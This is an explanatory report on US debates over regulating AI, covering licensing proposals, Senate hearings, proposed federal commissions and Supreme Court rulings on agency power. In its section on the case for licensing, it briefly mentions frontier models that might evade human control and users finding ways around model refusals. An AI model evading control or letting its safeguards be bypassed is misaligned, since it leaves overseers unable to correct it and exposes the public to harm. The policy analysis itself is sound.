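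In June the judge dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case because a federal statute bars certain state-law claims about false statements in connection with buying shares. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to write the false statements, but that argument brought their claims under this statute. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a familiar "switcheroo". He thinks one can read the March ruling to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material a model generates, but a trial judge's ruling on allegations doesn't bind other courts.

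In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed Section 230 for the federal courts in its region when it held in a social media case that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230*, called this a huge deal because the law's real value was ending bad cases as early as possible. The ten organisations had also feared losing early dismissal under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

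No court had clearly decided by then whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), published that month, still described the treatment of generative AI features that transform or summarise content as a question without precedent. Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, may provide one. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies their case as a possible test of Section 230. A user may have supplied the photograph and the request, but Grok made the new image. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes four people with similar complaints who, before getting to such questions, had to fight xAI's attempt to move their proposed class action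 from California to Texas.

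## Why did AI companies disagree about licensing?

AI companies disagreed about licensing partly because they sold different things. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences for the most capable models, while IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI and Google wanted existing agencies to regulate it. Anthropic cared more about mandatory testing than about which agency ran it. Meta, Stability AI and some venture investors defended open-weight models, which licensing could have made hard to publish. Most of these positions suited the company's business, but the companies also disagreed about where the danger came from and whether a regulator could control it.

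### What the companies sold

In 2023 OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 over the internet and kept the model on servers it could control. Altman's licensing plan would have applied to OpenAI before almost any other company. But OpenAI could afford lawyers and testers, and it could change or withdraw a model if a regulator objected. Any rival trying to catch up would have had to pass the same tests.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and rented out computing power through one of the world's largest cloud businesses. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, its president, Smith (2023), asked Congress to license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them. A licensed data centre would need good physical security and cybersecurity, and its operator would have to know who its customers were. Developers of these models would have to use licensed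 centres, a rule that would probably have sent Microsoft some customers. The rule also makes sense because inspectors can visit a data centre and its operator can cut off a dangerous customer.

IBM, which had told the senators in May to regulate uses of AI, sold AI mainly to other businesses. In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that it wanted an expert body such as NIST to advise each industry's regulators, rather than a single department for AI. Google was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT and had little reason to want a new agency that could delay its models. But medical regulators do know more about medicine than a new AI agency would, and Smith similarly said in September that nobody should move drug approvals out of the FDA. He and Google disagreed about whether the most powerful models also needed their own regulator.

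In July, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for tests that a model must pass before release. Anthropic promoted itself as a safety-minded company and already ran such tests, so a legal requirement would have cost it less than a competitor that had yet to start testing.

Licensing posed a bigger problem for companies that gave their models away. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could download and use for free. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving models away, and doing so put pressure on companies that charge for theirs. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, sent the senators a paper in May arguing that open models made AI more transparent and competitive. A licensing agency might well have demanded that a company recall a model, but neither Meta nor Stability AI could recall copies that people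 had already downloaded.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the most hostile argument in an essay that June. He compared the debate to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. In his view, some AI executives were like the bootleggers, hoping for rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups, so he also had a financial interest.

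A company's interest is a good reason to check its argument, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong. People who weren't running AI companies were also divided. Bengio and Russell had asked for licences in July, while Guha and other university researchers doubted that the government could run a licensing system well.

### Three witnesses on the framework

Smith was the framework's strongest supporter at the hearing on 12 September, four or five days after its release. He called it "a strong and positive step" and told Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", but said it could not deal with every problem. He also wanted the senators to add more about AI's benefits, especially its potential to make government services cheaper and easier to use.

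Ossoff asked Smith whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared a future "GPT-12" to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before an airline can fly it. He said developers might also have to tell the regulator when a large training run began and ended. His licensing proposal was narrower than Altman's in May, which would have required a licence for development too. In his written testimony, Smith acknowledged that Congress still had to consider the effect on open-source models.

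Smith also praised the framework for including "safety brakes", by which the senators meant notice and human review. He used the term for a way to shut down AI that controls something like the electricity grid. Developers would build the brake, and the companies using the system would have to test it regularly and prove they could operate it. Few AI systems had that much control in 2023, but he wanted the rules in place before that changed.

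Nvidia's chief scientist was more guarded. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", as driving, medicine and banking already are. When he spoke, he softened this to "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He told Ossoff that the law should depend on the application, because a model choosing a medical procedure can do far more damage than one controlling a building's temperature. He wrote that start-ups working on new models should face the same regulation as any other business.

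Nvidia sold chips to more than 40,000 companies, so it gained from there being as many AI developers as possible. Dally argued on technical grounds that AI is a program whose output can't cause harm unless someone connects it to something harmful. For critical applications, he wanted a person between the program's output and whatever it controlled. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction, not reality".

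Keeping a person in the loop would help protect a power grid, but it would not stop a person who intends harm. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen can carry out the instructions without connecting the chatbot to anything. Dally's confidence is also in tension with his own statement, in which he wrote that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and that developers should not release them until they were safe. Supporters of licensing shared this worry, but they did not want to leave it to developers to decide when a model was safe to release.

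The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, had no AI product to sell and wanted the most regulation. In Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, he described four popular policies as "half-measures":

- Transparency: people may learn how a system works and still have no power to change it.
- Reducing bias: a system that works equally well on everyone can also be used to watch or manipulate everyone.
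- Ethical principles: companies readily promise to avoid things that were never part of their business, and nobody can enforce the promise.
- Individual control: people faced with endless requests for consent end up clicking "I agree".

His best example was facial recognition. While lawmakers and companies responded with disclosure, ethical principles and consent, companies collected enormous numbers of images of faces from the internet. Making the software more accurate did not solve this. "Accurate AI systems are, if anything, more dangerous," he wrote, because they are more useful to people who use them for surveillance.

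Hartzog supported licensing because it would make a company justify its product before selling it, instead of leaving the public to prove harm afterwards. He also wanted AI companies to owe people legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, as some professionals do. He wanted to ban uses such as emotion recognition, predictive policing and fully automated hiring and firing. *Against AI Half Measures*, which he wrote with Richards and colleagues, makes the same case for drawing "substantive lines".

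He praised the senators for using several tools at once, though by his standard a licence granted for having the right paperwork would be another half measure. His own plan has a different weakness, because a duty of loyalty works well against a company that exploits its customers but wouldn't stop its chatbot from helping a customer who wanted to hurt somebody else.

Everyone at the hearing opposed half measures, so the phrase did little to distinguish their positions. Hirono told the witnesses, "I'm not sure what that means." Smith replied that they would have to define it, but added, "I bet we can all agree that half measures are not good enough." Hartzog later told Blumenthal that a half measure is necessary but not sufficient, creates the illusion that lawmakers have done enough, and leaves the companies' financial incentives unchanged.

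Hawley cared more about what Microsoft would do immediately than about a future licence. While pressing Smith to raise the minimum age for its chatbot, he asked why parents should trust the company. Smith said he wasn't asking for trust and "that's why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley replied, "There isn't a licensing obligation." He had found a weakness in the companies' support for regulation, since endorsing a law that Congress might never pass committed Microsoft to nothing. Kennedy doubted that senators were nearly ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected them to move in small steps.

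### The case for permission before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the fullest argument for licensing that summer. It focused on models that might evade human control, carry out major cyberattacks or help an amateur make a biological weapon. It argued that rules for particular industries would miss some of these dangers.

One argument is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers use more computing power and data, a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly, but some skills, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because people also find new abilities after a model's release. Users discovered that language models solved more problems when asked to think step by step, and giving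 a model a calculator or search engine can improve it without further training.

A developer also can't reliably control what people do with a model once it is in use. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In many cases the request itself is innocent. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write good propaganda, and the developer may not be able to tell which one a customer wants.

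The third reason is that models spread beyond their original developers. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within a week people had posted it on several websites. Other developers can also build their own version of a model. For example, a group of researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and publish the result.

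Together these points make release hard to reverse. A regulator can fine a company after a disaster, but it can't collect every copy of the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. The development licence would address the risk that a criminal or foreign government could steal a model before its release. It might require strong security and a risk assessment before training. They compared it with the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft, which can crash before they ever carry paying passengers.

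They also proposed matching the rules for release to the risk. A model with no serious dangers could go on sale without extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to monitor the model closely for a year or so. If the model had some dangerous uses, the developer could have to check customers' identities. A developer that could not control a severe risk should not release the model. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for a testing programme but did not include graduated rules like these.

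Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They did not ask for licences on the models of 2023, because they thought this might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Other supporters were less patient. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND Corporation, had told senators "we need a licensing regime", in testimony that *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes in its detailed plan for approving models.

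### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Andreessen's fear of a protected cartel had some academic support. Stanford HAI, summarising work by Guha and colleagues, warned that licensing could burden smaller organisations most, leaving a few rich companies with more of the market. Licensing could even make AI less safe if researchers who lacked money or lawyers had to give up useful work.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could favor large companies and lead to regulatory capture. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and government action against licensed companies that abused their dominance. To limit capture, they proposed making officials wait before working for companies they had regulated, rotating staff between roles, and consulting people outside the industry. These measures would help, but none would give the regulator an independent source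 of knowledge about the newest models.

"Frontier AI Regulation" had six lead authors, three of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its other contributors included Microsoft's chief scientist. They did not speak for their employers, and contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim. But the paper compares frontier AI with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, the same four industries that Altman had listed in his June letter to the senators. OpenAI's staff and its chief executive were probably drawing on the same internal thinking. The comparison may still be sound, but a Senate aide could easily have mistaken the paper and the letter for two independent opinions.

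A high threshold would exempt most small companies from licensing, as Altman had intended, and the fee would be negligible for a developer spending tens of millions of dollars on training. Delay could matter more, because a new company with one product might run out of money while waiting for approval, whereas Microsoft could keep selling its other products.

### Where to draw the line, and how to hold it

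A high compute threshold protects small developers only while it remains accurate. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, probably more than any developer had used to train a model by mid-2023. Such a figure goes out of date, as Altman had told Ossoff in May. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by whether a model might have dangerous abilities, but they acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a law.

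Some of them preferred to require a licence for any model that used more computing power than those already in use. This threshold would rise automatically, and companies would not need a licence to repeat what others had safely done. But it could exempt a model that used less computing power yet had the same abilities as one that had needed strict safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to track abilities as well as computing power and update its rules often. Dally's proposal to regulate applications avoids the need for a threshold, but it faces the problem Hirono had raised in May, that the same tool can serve harmless and harmful purposes.

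Ossoff thought enforcement was the harder problem. He asked how any government could control a model that enabled unsophisticated people to make weapons of mass destruction, since a finished model is easy to move. Dally said that even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive. Developers could train one in another country, and strict American rules might encourage the best of them to leave. Hartzog worried that trying to track every copy would require surveillance on a scale nobody had seen.

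Dally was right that models are easy to copy, but making a frontier model is much harder. Developers need huge numbers of chips, which is why Smith wanted to license data centres and make them check their customers, as banks have to do. Dally insisted that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI. At the same hearing, Smith told Blumenthal that the United States led the world in chips, cloud computing and the models themselves, and suggested combining the three in a new system of export controls. Such a lead gives a government some influence, though less than a monopoly would.

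A licensing law could also apply to foreign companies that wanted American customers. Anderljung and colleagues thought developers would be less likely to leave the country if the rules depended on where people used a model, since moving abroad would not exempt them. Smith hoped that allied countries would eventually accept one another's safety checks, as they do for aircraft.

None of this would help with open-weight models, because licensing can only control them before release. Anderljung and colleagues valued open models, which let academics study AI and hold its developers to account, but they thought developers should withhold potentially dangerous ones until they could show that release was safe. Security researchers similarly keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. But a dangerous ability in a model might never become safe to publish, so Meta and Stability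 AI could reasonably have feared a permanent ban on releasing such models.

If a foreign developer published an equally capable model a year later, an American licensing system would have delayed access to that capability by only a year. The delay could still be valuable if governments and companies used it to prepare defences, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA. It would not be worthwhile if American companies lost their lead and nobody prepared anything.

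### What would count as safe?

Supporters of licensing largely shared Guha and colleagues' doubts about safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous abilities, and warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules. They wanted governments to start by paying for better tests and requiring companies to share information, so that a licensing agency would later have standards to enforce.

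This is close to what Anthropic wanted, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Many supporters and critics of licensing could have agreed in 2023 to fund testing, but they would still have disagreed about what to do if a dangerous model arrived before the tests were ready. A regulator could block the model's release only with licensing power, though it might do so for bad reasons.

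Milder rules have the same problem. According to Stanford HAI, Guha and colleagues also found serious difficulties with disclosure, registration and auditing. An auditor needs to know what to check, and an official reading a company's disclosures needs to know which facts are alarming. But a bad standard does the most harm under licensing, because it can keep a useful product off the market.

### OpenAI changes its position

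In 2023, Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that could stop a company from releasing a model. His view of approval before release was very different when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how much it would harm the United States to follow what he described as Europe's heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

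OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. In August 2024 it opposed a California safety bill that did not require licences, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with federal officials and get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI stressed competition with China, where the company DeepSeek had recently released a strong open-weight model.

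In 2025, Altman told senators that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far as he learned more about how the world worked. He wanted a single, light federal framework that would let companies move quickly. He had raised a related concern about falling behind China at the May 2023 hearing.

OpenAI's critics had a simpler explanation. They said that supporting a licence had earned the company goodwill in 2023, when Congress was far from passing one, but that by 2025 the company had more products to release and a government that disliked regulation. Both explanations fit the timing. DeepSeek's success gave OpenAI a better argument about foreign competition and a stronger commercial reason to make it.

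Altman's change of position is harder to explain because in 2023 he had wanted licences for future models rather than existing ones. The models of 2025 were considerably more capable, so by his own reasoning the need for licences should have grown. He could have argued that the risks had proved more manageable than he expected, but his main argument to the Commerce Committee was about the burden of regulation.

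The White House made the same argument a year later. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary model testing was a reduced version of an earlier draft. According to the Hoover Institution, he withdrew that draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

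## What new federal agencies did members of Congress propose in 2023?

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework called for an "independent oversight body" but did not say who would lead it or who would choose its leaders. Two bills from other senators that year specified both. Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on 18 May, two days after Altman testified. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on 27 July, two days after the hearing on catastrophic risk. Both bills dealt mainly with large online platforms, such as social networks, and neither would have required a licence for an AI model.

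| | Framework's oversight body | Digital Platform Commission Act | Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Blumenthal and Hawley | Bennet and Welch | Warren and Graham |
| Leadership | Not specified | Five commissioners, at most three from one party | Five commissioners, at most three from one party |
| Appointment | Not specified | By the president, with Senate approval, for five years | By the president, with Senate approval |
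| Who comes under it | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses | Online platforms, except small ones and news organisations | Online platforms, with extra rules for the largest |
| Licences | For AI developers | None | For the largest platforms |
| Main powers | Licensing, audits, enforcement | Rules, investigations, orders, fines | Rules, investigations, licensing, enforcement |
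| Place of AI | The whole subject | Part of the "algorithmic processes" that platforms use | Mostly incidental, through platforms that also develop AI |
| Fate | Never became a bill | Lapsed in January 2025 without a committee vote | Lapsed in January 2025 without a committee vote |

### Bennet and Welch's commission

Bennet had introduced an earlier version in May 2022, but it never got past the Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk. The idea "gained steam" after Altman's testimony (Axios, 2023), and the new version dealt more directly with AI. Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) explains that the sponsors widened the definition of an "algorithmic process" to include software that generates content or makes decisions. They also added audits and public risk assessments for certain platforms.

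The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) supplies much of what the framework lacked. The commission could write binding rules, demand information and order a company to compensate its victims. Fines for knowing violations could reach 15% of a company's annual global revenue. Injured people and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill would authorise $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million a year from 2027.

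The commission's first compulsory job would have been to protect children by producing a code for designing services they use. The code would have been due within 180 days of the Senate confirming three commissioners. By the same deadline, the commission would only have had to decide whether to write rules on auditing the algorithms of "systemically important" platforms.

It is doubtful that ChatGPT would have counted as a platform. The bill defined a platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary "between users" and between users and a seller, which could be the service itself. The sponsors evidently meant to include AI, because they listed "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" among the things a service might offer. But the word "and" suggests that a platform had to do both, and in 2023 ChatGPT did not connect its users with one another. The auditing rules would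 have been even harder to apply, since a systemically important platform needed "significant engagement among users". A developer that let people download its model would have fitted the definition of a platform even less well than ChatGPT.

Welch told the May hearing, "You don't build an AI system without getting a license," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The bill he introduced two days later did not require a license. The word "licensee" appears once, in a clause about who receives copies of the commission's reports. The drafters probably copied it from the 1934 law that created the Federal Communications Commission, which has an almost identical clause.

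### Warren and Graham's licences

Warren and Graham proposed requiring licences for the largest platforms, issued by a new office within their commission. The office could have revoked a licence for repeated, serious lawbreaking. Because the requirement depended on a company's size, a small laboratory could have built a dangerous model without a licence. In May, however, Graham had asked Altman about licensing the AI tools themselves.

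The bill's official purpose, according to LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), was to regulate platforms on matters including competition, transparency, privacy and national security. That list does not include AI, but the commission would have had some influence over it because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all ran large platforms and developed AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably too small in 2023 to need a licence.

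Warren and Graham wrote their bill as an amendment to the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, which helps explain why it went to the Judiciary Committee. Graham was that committee's senior Republican, but the bill did not get a vote. Bennet and Welch's bill went to the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows no action on it after the day it was referred.

### Studying first

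Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, California Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, wanted Congress to take advice before creating a new agency. Their National AI Commission Act, introduced in June 2023, would have created a temporary commission of 20 people from computer science, industry, labour, civil society and government, with each party choosing half. The commission would have reported after six months, one year and two years, recommending how to regulate AI and whether this required a new agency.

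Lieu had argued in January 2023 for a dedicated AI agency, and saw the commission as a way to work out what the agency should regulate and by what standards. Working these out first was reasonable, because the framework settled little about either question, but it was also slow. Even if Congress had passed the bill at once, the main recommendations would not have arrived until the second half of 2024, and Congress would then have had to write and pass another law. The bill never received a vote. In February 2024 the House set up a bipartisan AI task force with Lieu as co-chair, which could do some of the same work without a statute.

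### Welch's case for delegating

Welch told the May hearing that after serving in both chambers he had decided it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". He thought more study by Congress would not solve this, and that Congress should define an agency's job and let the agency deal with social media and AI as they changed. He said Congress had done this before, when the railroads were "running rampant over the interest of farmers" and when Wall Street had no basic rules.

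The precedents for an AI agency are the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which it created in 1934. In each case, lawmakers had a fairly stable aim, such as reasonable freight rates or honest information for investors, and wanted specialists to apply it to changing facts. Similarly, an AI statute could require developers to control dangerous capabilities, and an agency could update the tests for them.

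The railroad commission's history is also a warning. Court decisions left it with little power over rates until Congress strengthened it in 1906. Critics later accused it of protecting railroads and trucking companies from competition, and Congress abolished it at the end of 1995. Welch did not discuss this history, but he acknowledged that regulation could become "too cumbersome".

Commissions can also be slow. Bennet and Welch's bill included an 18-person council to draft codes and technical standards, with a third of the seats for the platforms. The council would vote on a proposal 180 to 360 days after the process began, and the public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment. The commission would start the usual federal rulemaking procedure only after that. These preliminary steps would take at least seven months and possibly fifteen, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than four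 months after ChatGPT.

The commission could have written rules directly, without the council, which would have been faster. Even fifteen months was fast compared with Congress, which, according to the sponsors, had not passed a law that meaningfully regulated technology or telecommunications companies since 1996.

### Why not use the regulators that already exist?

Montgomery had argued in May that existing regulators could start addressing AI's problems immediately. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the obvious candidate because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In April 2023 it and three other federal bodies announced that the laws they enforced already applied to automated systems, and by July it was investigating OpenAI. It had also made several companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data, so the government could already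 force a company to destroy a model in some circumstances.

The agency proposed in Bennet and Welch's bill could have been slow to issue its first rules, because the deadlines for them would not begin until the Senate had confirmed three commissioners. Confirmation had delayed a new agency before. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013.

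In a summary of the bill, Senator Michael Bennet's office (2024) argued against relying on the FTC and the Justice Department because they lacked expert staff, had to watch the whole economy, and had reacted to problems after they arose, while the country needed long-term rules.

The complaint about staff is an argument for more money. The FTC's 2023 budget was about $430 million, less than the $500 million a year that the sponsors eventually wanted for their new commission. Congress could have more than doubled the FTC's budget with that money. Blumenthal's warning about resources applies equally to the FTC and the new commission.

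The other two reasons are better. An agency that also handles mergers, scams and false advertising may never give AI its full attention. The FTC also generally can't act unless a company has done something unlawful or is about to. It could pursue a developer that lied about its safety tests, but it had no general power to make every developer pass a test before releasing a model. Congress could have given it that power, but that would have meant building a licensing agency inside the FTC.

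The choice between existing regulators and a new agency depends largely on the type of harm. Existing regulators knew a good deal about loan discrimination and fraud, which a new agency would have had to learn. But none was responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model was too dangerous to release. Bennet and Welch expected to need both kinds of regulator. Their commission would have signed agreements with the FTC, the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission to divide overlapping work.

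### Loper Bright and unclear statutes

Welch's plan assumed that an expert agency could adapt a general statute to new technology. In 2023 agencies still had some room to do this under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute about whether herring fishing companies had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's opinion, but they do not have to accept it just because the law is unclear. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as an example. She thought Congress was bound to leave gaps in such a law and would not want judges to fill them.

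Before 2024, the commission proposed in Bennet and Welch's bill could have ruled that a chatbot such as ChatGPT was a platform and had a decent chance of defending that ruling in court. Now a judge would decide the question by interpreting the word "and" in the bill. The framework's phrase "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" would cause similar trouble if Congress copied it into a statute.

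After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Bennet and Welch did this in one place, by letting the commission define which platforms had "significant nationwide economic, social, or political impacts". An AI law could similarly let a regulator set a compute threshold and revise it every year. Judges also still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model failed a test. But Congress has to delegate each power more explicitly than before, which requires more foresight, and Welch already thought Congress could not keep up.

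### Trump v. Slaughter and the meaning of "independent"

Lawyers who call a federal agency independent usually mean that the president cannot fire its leaders over a policy disagreement. The law that created the FTC lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress gave many other commissions similar protection.

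President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without giving a cause, the ABA Journal reported. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president alone. Anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president, which the majority took to mean that the president must be able to fire them at will. The Court treated three of the FTC's activities as executive: issuing binding regulations, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court. It did not define the full extent of executive power, but it counted carrying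 out Congress's instructions against private parties as part of that power.

Refusing a company permission to release an AI model would almost certainly meet that description. Congress could still create a commission to license AI, but it probably could not stop a president from firing the commission's members. The same applies to the AI oversight boards proposed in 2026, if they would have similar powers.

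The Court made an exception on the same day for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, with the administration losing because it had not let the Fed official argue her case. The Court also upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal at will, relying on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI regulator founded in the 2020s would not have.

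The practical danger is that a president could dismiss an official for refusing a licence to a political ally's company, or for granting one to a critic's. Officials would know this when making decisions, so a president might never need to fire anybody. The majority argues that voters can hold a president responsible but not a commissioner. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that only removable officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people". This argument has some force for AI, since a licensing body could delay one of the country's most valuable industries. But voters choose a president only once every four years, on many other issues, and are unlikely to punish one over a single licence.

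Bennet and Welch's bill would have offered commissioners little protection from removal even before the ruling, because it has no clause limiting the president's power to remove them. The SEC's statute has no such clause either. Lawyers had generally assumed that SEC members were protected anyway, but that assumption is now hard to sustain. The bill's limit of three commissioners from one party would not help much. A president could fire the two from the other party and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three would still be a quorum.

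Congress could require four commissioners to be present, or a supermajority for important decisions, so that at least one member of the minority party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service lists both as possible responses, but notes that they could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If companies needed a licence to release an AI model, a commission that could not act would block new releases. Companies could release models freely, however, if the law only gave the commission a power to object.

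The effect on an agency's staff is less clear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, but the Court did not decide that question. The answer would matter a great deal to an AI regulator, because scientists ranked well below the commissioners would run the tests, and their reports would often determine whether a model was safe to release.

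The ruling also changes the politics of creating an agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the three dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. A senator considering an AI regulator now has to consider that a president from the other party could control it. The ruling also removes one argument for using the FTC instead, because its members are no better protected from removal than the head of a new agency would be.

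*Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from keeping regulators independent of the companies they regulate, for example by barring commissioners from owning shares in companies with a significant interest in the commission's work, as Bennet and Welch's bill would have done. Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A body that tested models and reported to Congress, but had no power over the companies, might therefore be free of presidential control. Lieu, Buck and Eshoo's commission would have been closer to this than any of the proposed regulators.

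Congress can also give enforcement powers to people the president can't fire, such as state attorneys general, who answer to their own states, and private citizens, who can sue without an official's approval. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework provided for enforcement by both groups, as did Bennet and Welch's bill. Hawley objected that industry captured agencies, and since *Slaughter*, the president might capture them too.

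## Why was the framework never written as a bill?

Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley seems to have publicly explained why the framework never became a bill. The best-supported explanation is that its main idea, a licence for powerful AI models, was hard to turn into legal language and would have needed a new regulator that several Republicans distrusted. Lobbying, the 2024 election and rivalry within the Senate also slowed AI legislation, but they are better explanations for why finished bills stalled than for why nobody published this one.

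### Sixteen months without a text

When the two senators released the framework, Kang reported that they planned to introduce bills based on it, and Blumenthal said they wanted "very specific and definite results". The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing on 12 September 2023 shows that Blumenthal began to say "we hope" for legislation by the end of the year, then changed this to "I hope, at least". The change may have meant nothing, but Hawley gave no deadline of his own that day.

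2023 ended without a bill text, and the subcommittee moved on to narrower subjects. On 10 January 2024 it discussed how journalists and others could protect their work from AI companies, Senator Josh Hawley's office reported. A session on 16 April covered elections and sexual deepfakes, according to his office's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024).

The subcommittee returned to the framework on 17 September 2024. *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an announcement from Senator Blumenthal's office, listed the session as the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress. A year after releasing the framework, Blumenthal still called it a draft. He thanked Durbin for supporting it but said he would not hold Durbin to supporting the bill, "because the text is important". He added of the text, "We hope it will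 be available very, very shortly," according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

That suggests somebody was working on a draft, but none seems to have circulated publicly. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a copy saved the day after the hearing, which was still the outline of principles. The Congress ended on 3 January 2025. When the senators announced a different bill in the next Congress, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office, still called their earlier work a framework.

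### The insiders' hearing

The four witnesses at the September 2024 hearing had all worked for AI companies or helped oversee one. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and William Saunders had spent three years on its technical staff. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

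Their evidence made it harder to rely on the companies' promises. Toner described a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new products, probably the one Altman had told the committee about in 2023. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurances about testing and asked if they were accurate. Toner said one could describe the company's work that way, but the question was how much testing was enough and who decided.

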